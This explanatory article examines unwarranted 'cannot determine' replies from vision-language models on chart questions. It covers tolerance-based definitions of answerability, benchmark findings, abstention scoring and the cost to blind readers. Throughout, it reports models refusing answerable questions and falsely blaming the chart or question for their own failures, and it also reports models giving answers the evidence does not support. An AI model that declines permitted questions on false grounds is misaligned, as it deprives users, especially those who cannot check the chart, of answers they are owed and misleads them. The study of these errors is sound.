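# Unwarranted "cannot determine" answers from vision-language models on chart questions

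## What happens when a model says that a chart does not contain the answer?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and replies in text. In chart question answering, a user gives the model a picture of a chart and a question about it, and the model replies with a number or a few words. Sometimes it replies that the chart does not give enough information. That reply can be correct, since every chart leaves things out, but models also give it when the answer is clearly visible in the chart.

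Suppose a bar chart shows the number of bicycle shops in five cities. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 50, with a value marked at every ten, and the bars are not labeled with their values. The bar for Lyon ends halfway between 30 and 40. A user asks how many bicycle shops Lyon has, and the model replies that there is not enough information because the bar has no label. The model is right about the missing label, but a reader can still tell from the axis that Lyon has about 35 shops.

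Naming the parts of a chart makes the mistake easier to describe. Marks are the shapes that represent data, such as bars, lines, points or slices. Axes are the scales for measuring the marks, and ticks are the short strokes along an axis, usually with values beside them. Gridlines extend the ticks across the plot so that readers can compare marks with distant ticks. A legend shows which colour or pattern represents each group of data. Data labels are numbers printed on or next to the marks.

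When a chart has data labels, answering a simple question mostly requires reading text. Without them, the reader has to find the top of the bar and the ticks above and below it, then estimate where the top falls between them. *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) criticises an older, widely used chart test because most of its charts print the numbers directly on the marks, which reduces the need for visual reasoning.

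A vision-language model converts the image into lists of numbers, combines them with the words of the question, and generates a reply one token at a time. It produces both "35" and "not enough information" this way, and it can give either reply without first comparing the bar with the axis.

### Four outcomes

Declining to answer is called abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on text models, defines it as "the refusal to answer a query". Whether an abstention is a mistake depends on the question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) calls a question answerable if the available evidence unambiguously supports at least one answer, and unanswerable if nobody could reliably determine an answer from that evidence, including when several competing answers are equally defensible. For charts, the definition also needs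 a margin of error, because a value such as 35 can only be estimated from an axis marked in tens.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four outcomes.

| | The chart settles the question | The chart leaves the question open |
|---|---|---|
| **The model answers** | An answer, which may be right or wrong | Unsupported answer |
| **The model abstains** | Unwarranted abstention | Justified abstention |

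The reply about Lyon is an unwarranted abstention. A model that regularly gives such replies tends toward over-abstention. The opposite error is an unsupported answer. For example, a user might ask how many bicycle shops Lyon had ten years earlier, and the model might say 28, although the chart covers only one year. Even if 28 is correct, the chart doesn't support it. Questions with a false premise, such as one about the tallest bar in a chart that has only lines, also belong in the right-hand column.

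A wrong answer to an answerable question is a separate failure. If the model says that Lyon has 45 shops, it has misread the bar, but the user at least has a figure to dispute. Madhusudhan and colleagues count wrong answers separately by splitting the top left cell in two, which gives five outcomes.

Some replies give both an answer and a caveat, such as "About 35, though the chart does not print the exact value." *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test that uses questions about videos, counts a reply that hedges but still commits to an answer as an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test for text models, counts expressions of uncertainty or caveats as abstention. Wen and colleagues use the term partial abstention when a model says that it cannot answer and then offers a guess. The *TRAPSBench* rule suits charts better, because any reading of an unlabelled bar is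 approximate and a test should not penalize a model for saying so.

### Lack of evidence and refusal on safety grounds

Models also decline questions for reasons other than missing evidence. For example, a model may locate the right bar on a toxicology chart but refuse to state the lethal dose. Unlike such a refusal, which may be excessive, "not enough information" is a claim about what the chart contains, and anyone who can see the chart can check it.

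Wen and colleagues give three grounds for abstention: the query may be ambiguous or lack necessary context, the model may lack the knowledge or confidence to answer, or the question or answer may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. In their scheme, a designer scores each exchange on all three, and the system abstains completely if any score is zero. A user who sees only "I can't answer that" therefore can't tell which of the three grounds applied.

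*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates the same three grounds with pairs of text questions. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous until the year 2006 is added. No model can know who wrote an invented novel, but a model can know who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock raises a safety concern, unlike a request for one on planning meals. These grounds are logically distinct but less separate inside a model. Altering a small text model's internal activity along the direction that the researchers had linked to one ground also changed its abstention on the other two.

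Kirichenko and colleagues study questions that nobody could answer definitively from what the user has supplied, and they treat refusals based on policy, safety or copyright separately. In their example, a dog owner has a prescription of 5 milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, but does not state the dog's weight. Research on abstention in chart reading likewise concerns whether the information supplied is enough to answer the question.

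### How unanswerable questions entered the tests

The first large tests of this kind used text. In the original Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a system received a paragraph and a question, and had to pick out the words in the paragraph that answered the question. Every question had an answer in the paragraph, so a system could do well by choosing the phrase that looked most closely related to the question, without checking that the paragraph supported it. When the answer was missing, such systems tended to make "unreliable guesses" (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018, *Know What You Don't Know*).

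For the reading test SQuAD 2.0, paid online workers wrote 53,775 questions that the test's paragraphs could not answer. Each question had to be on topic, and each paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but it does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is the tempting wrong answer. The best system the researchers tried scored 66.3 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, while people scored 89.5. The same design had scored 85.8 on the earlier version of the test.

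Two smaller findings in that work concern the opposite error, unwarranted abstention. A program that abstained on every question would have scored 48.9, because nearly half of the test questions were labelled unanswerable. When the researchers inspected 100 of these by hand, they found that seven did have an answer. On those seven, the marking scheme rewarded abstention and penalised the correct reply.

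*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) collected more than 31,000 questions from blind people who had taken a picture with a phone and asked about it aloud, such as what kind of soup this is or when the carton expires. Some questions were unanswerable without being written that way, because someone who cannot see a picture cannot check that it is in focus or shows the date. Ten online workers answered each question. They could reply "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor to use, or "unanswerable" if the picture did not contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the replies were one or the other.

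The two labels also apply to charts. A blurred screenshot may hide values that a sharper copy would show, but a chart of 2020 sales has no 2019 data at any resolution. In the VizWiz experiments, abstaining also depended heavily on training. Models trained on an earlier collection of photographs got at most about 7% of the unanswerable questions right, while the same designs trained on VizWiz got about 80% right.

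Unanswerable questions came later to research on charts. *VizAbility* (2023), a system that answers blind users' questions about charts, already had a separate category for "unanswerable queries". Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) present CharXiv as the first chart-reading test to include such questions, following the example of SQuAD 2.0. ChartQAPro also included them in 2025.

### Why designers wanted abstention, and what they could miss

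All these tests encouraged models to decline questions they had too little evidence to answer, and for a good reason. Madhusudhan and colleagues argue that a test in which every question has an answer leads developers to build models that always respond. That is dangerous where the evidence may be incomplete, as in medical images or legal documents.

Recent measurements on photographs suggest that the worry about unsupported answers is still justified. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested eleven vision-language models on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Given only the picture and the question, the eight open models abstained on an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable questions, and the three closed models on 16.3%. Both groups almost never abstained on answerable questions, so under these conditions nearly all their mistakes about whether to answer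 were unsupported answers.

He and Chen then changed the instruction, asking the same models to judge, yes or no, whether each question was answerable. The closed models identified 94.9% of the unanswerable questions but accepted only 68.4% of the answerable ones. For the open models, the figures were 78.0% and 77.2%. The change of wording made models that had hardly ever rejected an answerable question reject between a fifth and a third of such questions. However, the images were photographs, not charts, and a yes-or-no verdict differs somewhat from declining to answer in conversation.

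If that test had contained only its unanswerable half, the closed models would have looked close to perfect under the second instruction, and the score would not have shown that they also declined to answer answerable questions. A program that always printed "cannot be determined" would have scored 100%. Measuring this error requires including answerable questions and counting how often models abstain on them.

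Some tests pair answerable questions with unanswerable ones. *Dr. No* (2026) describes MM-UPD, in which each answerable question about an image has an unanswerable partner. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit only if it answers the first and abstains on the second. AbstentionBench also includes answerable questions, but Kirichenko and colleagues focus on the share of unanswerable questions on which models abstain, rather than on unwarranted abstentions, because they found that when text models did abstain, they were usually right to.

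### What each error costs a reader

When a model gives an unsupported answer, the reader may act on a number that the chart does not back. An unwarranted abstention withholds an answer that the chart does contain, and also misinforms the reader about the chart. The reader may look for another source, drop the question, or conclude that the publisher left the figure out. For a sighted reader with the chart on screen, the harm is usually small because a glance at the axis corrects the error.

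A blind reader cannot check the model's answer by glancing at the chart. *Touching or Chatting* (He, McCracken and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with twelve blind or low-vision people who had questioned an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about two complicated kinds of chart. The participants rated its help in exploring new data at 4.75 out of 5. But one of them wanted to know how many curves there were in a violin plot, a chart whose outline swells where many values lie, and found that the AI "wasn't really able to say". For that, the participant concluded, "I would need to physically see it." The remark doesn't make clear whether the assistant declined outright or gave a vague reply. Either way, the participant did not learn the number of curves, which a sighted reader would normally count from the outline.

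Checking a reply takes effort and often another person's help. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) lists the methods recorded in earlier studies: blind users test the system with a question they already know the answer to, feel or listen for themselves, get help from someone who can see, or compare the reply with another device's. In the interviews for *More Than Just Access* (2026), participants generally could not verify AI descriptions on their own, and one caught a wrong measurement only through prior knowledge of the subject. Such knowledge can help a user spot an implausible number, but it is less useful when the reply is "not enough information" and there is no number to judge.

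Supplying references with each answer has the same problem. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) presents a prototype that links its answers to the parts of a document they draw on, but its designers caution that the links may not be a practical way for a blind reader to check anything. An abstention has even less to link to, and to refute it, the reader would have to find the missing value, which is what they had asked the model to do.

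Accessibility researchers often recommend that AI systems be open about their limits. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) recommends this based on studies of how blind and low-vision people deal with AI descriptions. The advice is sound as a defence against invented details, but a false "the chart does not show this" sounds just like an honest admission of those limits, and a reader who has learned to distrust confident answers has little reason to doubt it.

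## When does a chart contain enough information to settle a question?

The unlabelled bar for Lyon appears to end halfway between 30 and 40, so a reader can estimate 35 shops but cannot rule out 34 or 36. The chart still settles whether Lyon has more than 30 shops, because every plausible reading of the bar is above 30.

The same reasoning leads to a working definition of an answerable question, which comes from no single study. A question is answerable if at least one data table could have produced the visible chart, allowing for the error that a careful reader makes, and all such tables give the same answer. Numerical answers need only agree within a tolerance *τ*. If *q(t)* is the answer that table *t* gives, there must be some value *a* such that |*q(t)* − *a*| ≤ *τ* for every table *t*. This can be checked without listing the tables, by finding the highest and lowest answers that the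 chart allows and confirming that they are no more than 2*τ* apart. For Lyon, readings from 34 to 36 pass with a tolerance of 1 shop and fail with a tolerance of 0.1.

Database researchers reason similarly about gaps in records. *Uncertainty Annotated Databases* (2019) describes an incomplete database as a set of "possible worlds", each a complete version of the data that might be the true one. An entry is certain if it appears in every world and possible if it appears in at least one. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014), a doctoral thesis, counts a query as complete when its certain and possible answers are the same. Applying this test to charts also requires an allowance for reading error.

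Charts also hide some changes in the data, even from careful readers. *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design* (Kindlmann and Scheidegger, 2014) calls these changes "confusers". A confuser makes a question unanswerable only if it changes the answer. For example, viewers may not be able to see a change from 35 to 36 shops in Lyon, but they can still tell whether Lyon has more than 30.

Madhusudhan and colleagues require the evidence to support an answer unambiguously, which classifies most questions the same way as the working definition. Their definition does not state how far apart two numbers must be to count as competing answers. Read literally, it would make the value of any unlabelled bar unanswerable, since readings such as 34 and 35 are about equally defensible. It deals more directly with contradictions. To create unanswerable items, they added captions that contradicted the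 evidence, and swapped units or currencies. The working definition requires at least one table to fit the chart because a contradiction can rule out every table, as when a bar ends at 30 but is labelled 40.

### Reading error and tolerance

The usual marking rule in chart question answering accepts any number within 5% of the true value. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) gives the rule as |*y* − *ŷ*| / |*y*| ≤ 0.05, plus a safeguard against division by zero, where *y* is the true value and *ŷ* is the model's answer. If the true value is 35 shops, the rule accepts answers from 33.25 to 36.75. It would be far too loose for dates, since 5% of 2020 is 101 years, and ChartQAPro requires an exact match for years.

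Garre, Mutty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chartography* that no single percentage tolerance suits every chart. Their test has 100 questions that professionals wrote about charts from their own fields, and for 51 of them the expert set a range of acceptable answers to suit the chart. On a contour map of wind speeds, for example, anything from 140 to 150 mph may be acceptable where the expert's answer is 150, but a 5% tolerance would reject 140. A growth chart with fine gridlines lets a reader find a height to within half a centimetre, but the same tolerance would accept anything from about 96 to 106 cm for a true height of 101 cm.

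A tolerance can also be tighter than people can meet. In *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on charts without printed values and allowed an error of 2%, because they had found that human estimates consistently fall within that margin. Yet people scored only 78.6% overall, with about 94% on computer-generated line charts and 57% on area charts. Some of them may have looked at the wrong series rather than misjudged a height. Even so, the area-chart score makes it doubtful that those charts give a human reader enough information to determine values to within 2%.

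A margin set as a percentage of the value is also stricter for short bars than for tall ones. On an axis from 0 to 50, 2% of 45 is 0.9 and 2% of 5 is 0.1, although a reader can place both bar tops about equally well. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang et al., 2026), which tests software that extracts data from documents, accepts small differences where the software has to estimate a chart value from an axis. For such values, a margin set as a percentage of the axis range would treat both bars alike, since 2% of the range is 1 unit for either.

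### Routes to an answer

The easiest way to answer a chart question is to copy a printed label, and the next easiest is to estimate from the axis. One question from Garre and colleagues asks for the height at the 50th percentile for a four-year-old girl. The reader finds age four on the horizontal axis, goes up to the 50th-percentile curve and across to the height scale, and reads 101 cm. Tests often require such estimates. According to *ChartAgent* (2025), more than 75% of the images in ChartBench, a widely used chart test, have no printed values.

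When an answer requires arithmetic on several estimates, their errors combine. Suppose that two bars read as 34 and 47, each to within 2 units. The true values then lie between 32 and 36 and between 45 and 49, so the second bar must be larger. The gap is at least 45 − 36 = 9 and at most 49 − 32 = 17. A reader can therefore determine from the chart that the gap exceeds 5, but not whether it exceeds 12. Neither bar's value can be read to one decimal place. The best estimate of the gap is 13, with an error of up to 4, or about 31%, even though the error on each bar is at most 6%.

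*MaterialFigBENCH* (2026), a test of college-level materials science, shows how such errors affect a longer calculation. The reader takes two points from a line on a logarithmic scale, and each reading is uncertain by 0.1. The slope between them gives an activation energy, the energy barrier that a process has to overcome, of 185.7 to 198.5 kJ/mol, or about 192 give or take 3%. Extending the line to zero on the horizontal axis gives the pre-exponential factor, which could be anywhere from 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s, a more than fourfold range. With a tolerance of 5%, the two readings are therefore precise enough to determine the activation energy but not the pre-exponential factor.

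A reader can sometimes calculate an unlabeled value from the labeled ones. If a pie chart labels two of its three slices 45% and 30%, the third must be 25%, because the slices add up to 100%. If the designer rounded the labels to whole numbers, the third slice's true share is between 24% and 26%. A reader can't calculate the number of people in that slice unless the chart also gives the total. If the total is 200, the slice contains about 50 people.

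*ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a test built from charts found on 184 websites, includes a harder question whose answer must be found by subtraction. A flow diagram traces the 8.3 billion tonnes of plastic ever produced, and the question asks how much of it was recycled before being incinerated. The diagram shows 6% going to recycling and 1% returning to use. It also shows 59% discarded in total and 55% discarded after a single use, so the other 4% was recycled first. That leaves 6 − 1 − 4 = 1%, or 0.083 billion tonnes, incinerated after recycling. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both replied that the amount could not be determined from the chart, and both replies were marked wrong.

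That answer key treats the printed percentages as exact. If they are rounded, each of the four could be off by up to half a point, and the remainder could be anything from 0% to 3%. By the working definition, the chart would then show only that at most about 0.25 billion tonnes took this route. Gemini's stated reason, that the diagram does not show how the recycled plastic divides between landfill and incineration, was still mistaken, because the difference between 59% and 55% shows this at least roughly.

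An unknown total does not matter if it cancels. In the pie chart, the 45% slice is one and a half times the 30% slice whatever the total *N* is, since 0.45*N* / 0.30*N* = 1.5. Likewise, if two bars start at zero on an axis without numbers, a bar twice as tall as the other represents twice as much. If the slices come from two pies with different totals, the totals do not cancel, and 45% of a small group may be fewer people than 30% of a large one.

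Questions about order or limits may not need exact values. Tang and colleagues give the example of a line chart showing the number of posts per year about decision fatigue, where the question is how many years had 12 or fewer posts. The vertical axis is too coarse to read exact values for most years, but the chart labels the 2016 point as 12. The line slopes down from 2015 to 2016 and up from 2016 to 2017, so 2015 and 2017 both had more than 12 posts. Comparing the remaining points with the height of 2016 gives a total of five years. Every table of values consistent with the chart gives this answer, even though 2015 could have had 14 posts or 18. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to estimate the values instead and answered six.

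A single observation can also rule out all the alternatives. In another ChartMuseum item, coloured arcs show how far paper planes flew on each day of the week, and the question is which day had the widest range of distances. The shortest and longest arcs in the chart are both in Friday's colour. No other day can have a wider range, so a model can answer without measuring the other days' ranges.

The hardest questions combine evidence from several places, such as two panels, or a chart and its caption. If the pie chart shows no total but the caption mentions 200 respondents, the reader can work out that the blank slice stands for about 50 people. *VeriSciQA* (2025), a collection of questions about scientific figures, rates a question as completely self-contained if the figure, the caption and the question's wording together supply everything needed to answer it.

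In a ChartMuseum item about *The Simpsons*, the question includes a number that saves the reader from counting a full row of the chart. The chart is a grid with a row for each season and a square for each episode. The question asks for the median number of episodes over the first nine seasons and adds that season 9 had 25. The rows for seasons 6 to 9 are equally long, and longer than the other five, so those four seasons had 25 episodes each. The next longest row is one square shorter, and the median of nine values is the fifth highest, so the answer is 24.

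### What a chart leaves open

In *Designing for Disclosure in Data Visualizations*, Mehta, Kindlmann and Kale (2025) use the term "disclosure gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information in its chart. All 425 examples they studied, drawn from 132 research papers, used at least one operation that affects what the chart discloses. A model that abstained whenever a chart left something out would abstain on every chart. The gap matters only if the missing information could change the answer to the question.

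Charts of averages often lack the information needed to answer questions about individual values. A bar showing a mean commute of 30 minutes could describe two employees who both travel for 30 minutes, or one who travels for 10 and one who travels for 50, so it cannot settle how many people travel for more than 40 minutes. Grouping has a similar effect because a bar for ages 20 to 29 does not show how many people are 27. Sometimes the designer withholds this detail on purpose. Mehta and colleagues describe a biostatistician who wants to show partners the clusters in patient data without revealing any individual patient. A model would be correct to abstain from answering a question about one patient in such a chart.

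Other kinds of missing information are easier to notice. If the axis has no numbers, bars of 3 and 6 look the same as bars of 300 and 600, so a reader can determine the ratio but not the values. If the chart covers five cities and the user asks about a sixth, the chart is consistent with any value for the sixth.

Most charts also can't settle questions about causes or forecasts. If sales rise after an advertising campaign, the campaign may have worked, or a competitor may have closed. A line that ends in 2025 is compatible with any value for 2026. *ChartHal* (2025), a test of invented content in chart answers, includes open-ended questions about missing information. A reply to one of these passes if it makes clear that the information is missing, and it may add a guess if the guess is worded as speculation.

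A question with a false premise differs from one that asks for a missing value. If a chart shows sales rising throughout 2023, "Why did sales fall in 2023?" has no answer, because sales do not fall in any table that fits the chart. But the chart contains enough information to correct the user, so a reply that sales rose in 2023 is more useful than "not enough information".

### Borderline cases

Suppose a line joins a point at 40 for 2020 to a point at 50 for 2022, and a user asks about 2021. The line passes through 45. If the data come from a survey held every two years, the line only connects the two results, and the true figure for 2021 could have been almost anything. If the line traces a continuous record, such as temperature, the value at 2021 is as reliable as any other on the line. Charts often do not show which case applies. The wording of the question can help. If the user asks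 what the line shows at 2021, the answer is 45 in either case, but the true figure can be read from the chart only if the line is a continuous record.

In ChartQAPro, Masry and colleagues include hypothetical questions, which add an assumption to the chart and require an estimate based on its trends. They treat these questions as answerable. Under the working definition, such a question is answerable only if the chart and the assumption together determine the answer. For example, a chart of yearly sales through 2025 settles what sales would be in 2026 if they grew by the same amount as in the previous year. Without such a rule, an estimate may be sensible, but the chart does not settle it.

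Whether a chart settles a question can also depend on the reader's background knowledge. Garre and colleagues allow whatever a specialist in the field would know. One of their questions concerns riprap, the layer of stones that protects the ground where a pipe discharges water. For the 48-inch pipe in the question, the flow is below the range of the chart's curve. Standard engineering practice in this case is to use the lowest value on the curve, here 26 feet, and add the pipe's diameter of 4 feet, which gives 30 feet. Many models instead extended the curve beyond its range, and one arrived at 44 feet. A lay reader who didn't know the standard practice could fairly conclude that the chart gives no answer.

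VeriSciQA's rating scale allows general knowledge of a field but not facts that appear only elsewhere in the same paper, such as the definition of a symbol. This distinction is sensible because knowing how to read a type of chart, or that a year has twelve months, helps a reader use the evidence in the chart. If a reader instead remembers last year's sales from a news report, the chart still does not contain the answer. Garre and colleagues exclude questions that someone could answer without seeing the chart.

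Words like "about" and "exactly" can also change whether a chart contains enough information. From a bar with no printed value, a reader can answer "about how many shops does Lyon have?" but usually not "exactly how many?" An exact answer is sometimes possible because shops come in whole numbers. If the axis ran only to 10 and a reader could place the bar at 7 to within 0.3, the count would have to be 7.

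Most questions don't say how precise the answer must be, so that depends on the marking scheme. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) required an exact match on nine numerical questions from one graph-reading test and accepted answers within 5% on three other tests. For a bar with no printed value, accepting an estimate is usually fairer, since a person who asks what a bar shows rarely expects more precision than the axis allows.

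### Printed numbers or inference

Much of the disagreement about whether a chart gives an answer comes from using two different standards. A strict standard counts only values printed on the chart, while an inferential standard counts anything that follows from the visible chart, within the tolerance. The two standards label many questions differently, and the working definition uses the inferential one.

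| Chart and question | Only printed values count | Inference counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bar labelled 35: how many shops? | Answerable | Answerable |
| Unlabelled bar halfway between 30 and 40: about how many shops? | Unanswerable | Answerable |
| The same unlabelled bar: exactly how many shops? | Unanswerable | Unanswerable |
| Pie with slices of 45%, 30% and a blank: what share is the blank? | Unanswerable | Answerable |
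| Line chart of posts: how many years had 12 or fewer? | Unanswerable | Answerable |
| Bars on an axis without numbers: what is the value of the tallest? | Unanswerable | Unanswerable |

A milder version of the strict standard would allow arithmetic on printed numbers, which would make the question about the blank slice answerable but not the one about the unlabelled bar.

Tang and colleagues applied the strict rule in an experiment to separate reading a chart's text from looking at the chart. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to copy out all the text in each chart and to write "impossible to extract" wherever a value would have to come from the axes. They then asked the model the test questions, giving it this text without the image. On ChartQA, an older and widely used test, it answered 74.1% correctly, compared with 87.4% when it saw the charts. On ChartMuseum, it answered 15.2% correctly,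 compared with 61.3%. A wrong answer does not prove that the text was insufficient, but people given the same extracted text for ChartMuseum could not answer from it either. If the rule were used to define answerability, it would wrongly class a large part of ChartMuseum as unanswerable.

Tang and colleagues avoided the question of tolerance in their own test. Where a chart has no printed values, they ask only for comparisons with a single correct answer, such as which bar is tallest. This makes marking reliable and still gives credit for inference, but it leaves out estimating the value of an unlabelled bar, the simplest case in which the two standards give different results.

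The choice of standard can also affect a test before any model takes it. In *POLYCHARTQA*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a multilingual test from existing English questions and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each answer could be "reliably inferred from the chart". They removed every item the model flagged as unanswerable or inconsistent, about 17–20% of the original data. People then reviewed a random tenth of the remaining items and approved more than 98% of them. That review shows that few bad questions remained, but it didn't measure how many good ones had been removed. If Gemini's standard was too strict, some of the removed questions were answerable, and those would have been the ones on which a model is most likely to abstain without good reason.

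## How does a mistaken "cannot determine" differ from justified uncertainty?

A model may give the same reply in three different situations, so knowing what information a chart contains is not enough to judge an abstention. Suppose a model replies "the chart does not show this" to a question about bicycle shops in Lyon. If the user asked how many there were ten years ago, the chart lacks the information and the reply is true. If the user asked how many there are now, the chart has the information, but the model may be unable to read it reliably, perhaps because it often matches a city's name to the wrong bar. Or the model may read such bars well and could have answered 35.

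Two separate judgements apply to the reply: whether abstaining was a sensible decision, and whether the stated reason is true.

| Situation | Was abstaining sensible? | Is "the chart does not show this" true? |
|---|---|---|
| The chart lacks the information | Yes | Yes |
| The chart has it, but this model cannot read it reliably | Yes, if a mistake costs enough | No |
| The chart has it, and the model could have answered correctly | No | No |

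A "cannot determine" answer is unwarranted if the chart contains the information needed to answer, even when the model is likely to misread it and abstaining is prudent. A model that misreads half of all bars may do well to abstain, but the accurate explanation would be "I can't read this bar reliably". That explanation would also be more useful, because the reader would know to enlarge the image or ask someone else to look.

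A model that reads a chart badly sometimes cannot tell whether the chart contains the information needed. If it cannot read the legend, it cannot tell whether the legend lists the group in the question. The accurate reply would then be "I can't tell whether the chart shows this", which is a weaker claim than "the chart does not show this".

### When abstaining pays

Whether to abstain depends on how likely the model is to be right and how much a mistake costs. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. If the model is right with probability *p*, its average score from answering is

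*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c* = *p*(1 + *c*) − *c*.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

Suppose a model is 60% sure of a bar's height, meaning that 60% of its readings of such bars fall within the tolerance. If the penalty *c* is 1, the threshold is 50%. Answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. If *c* is 3, the threshold rises to 75% and answering earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. The same chart shows the bar's height in both cases, so even when the model should abstain, it would be false to say that the height cannot be determined from the chart.

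The stakes therefore partly determine whether a model cannot read a chart reliably enough or could have answered. For this model, the threshold is *c* = 1.5.

The precision of the answer matters too. The same model might be 60% sure that Lyon has 34 to 36 shops and 95% sure that it has 30 to 40. Even with *c* = 3, the wider answer would earn 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.80 on average if the marking scheme gave it full credit.

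The rule itself is old, and Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits it to a paper by Chow from 1970. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applied it to the grading of language models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. That amounts to *c* = 0, so a guess can never score worse than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine graded this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and telling the model that mistakes cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Setting *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*) and solving for *t* gives *c*/(1 + *c*), the same rule as above. A threshold of 0.75 therefore means a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper gives 2, which does not match its own formula.)

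A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, tests the idea on four leading models with 4,326 short factual text questions. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

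In one condition of the same trial, with no stated penalty, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Under the scoring rule, losing 10 right answers to avoid 19 wrong ones raises the score whenever *c* is above 10/19, or about 0.53. So a model following a sensible policy will still withhold some right answers, and one such case does not show that the policy was bad.

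An abstention does not show that the model applied a confidence threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open text models. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct.

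Confidence does seem to affect when some larger models abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B, given no threshold, tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 39%. Under the scoring rule, that threshold would suit a penalty of about 0.6. An abstention may therefore reflect low confidence or mostly the wording of the prompt, and neither is evidence about what a chart contains.

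### Blaming the question

A model that abstains because it lacks the ability to answer could report that reason, if it could distinguish its own limits from gaps in the question. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, built UA-Bench to test whether models can make this distinction. It has more than 3,500 text-only questions from six existing datasets. The answerable ones are olympiad mathematics problems and factual questions that normally require a web search or a database, which the models did not have. The unanswerable ones include questions with no objective answer and mathematics problems that lack a necessary condition.

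Each of the 18 models had to reason step by step and then either answer or choose one of two labels. "Data uncertain" meant the question was ambiguous or lacked information. "Model uncertain" meant the question had an answer the model could not reach. Ren and colleagues scored each label with an F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases the label catches with the share of its uses that are correct. They compared the unanswerable questions with the answerable ones the model had failed to answer correctly, giving the two groups equal weight.

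On the factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 72.0% for "data uncertain" but 29.0% for "model uncertain". Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 69.8% and 4.0%. The "data uncertain" scores are not far above the 66.7% that a program would get by labelling every question "data uncertain", since it would catch all the unanswerable questions and be right half the time. Four of the 18 models scored below 66.7% for "data uncertain", and the best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reached 78.2%.

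More reasoning did not reliably help. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-235B scored 84.8% for "model uncertain" without extended reasoning and 0.0% with it, although the version with extended reasoning solved slightly more of the problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning may bias a model towards assuming that a solution exists, so that it tends to attribute its failures to the question.

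Confident wrong answers also lower the "model uncertain" score, so a low score does not prove that a model wrongly attributes its failure to the question. But Ren and colleagues found clear cases of this when they read through the errors. One question asks which joke phrase an editor removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that could not supply it often called the question "vague" or "unverifiable". A false "the chart does not show this" is the same kind of error. Models also made the opposite mistake. Given a problem about chocolate-making that left out a necessary rate, they introduced symbols for the unknown quantities and then attributed the failure to their own inability to solve for them.

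UA-Bench does not separate all three situations, because it groups together every answerable question that a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined but could have got right. Some questions probably were of this kind, since models answered more of the factual questions correctly when the prompt required an answer than when it allowed abstention. The test also leaves out questions that are both flawed and too hard for the model. Results from text may overstate how well models would do with charts. In the video tests of *TRAPSBench*, models detected an impossibility in text about four times as readily as missing visual evidence.

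### Checks on a single reply

A user or tester who has only one "cannot determine" answer can ask the model more questions, which mainly help to show whether it could have answered the original one. Someone still has to look at the chart to establish whether the original question can be answered from it.

The simplest check is to ask the model which element is missing. If the answer is the figures for ten years ago and the chart has none, the reason is true. If the answer is the label on Lyon's bar, that label is absent but not needed. If the answer is that the axis has no numbers when it runs from 0 to 50, the reason is false, and the model has probably misread the image. The explanation does not prove what caused the abstention, because the model generates it afterwards.

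Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested models' claims of missing information by supplying the missing input. They asked ten vision-language models to name a film's genres from its poster or its plot summary alone. When a model said its input was insufficient, adding the other input changed its answer in a median of 77.6% of cases. The claims were therefore somewhat informative, but the models made them for a median of only 13.9% of the films where the added input changed the answer.

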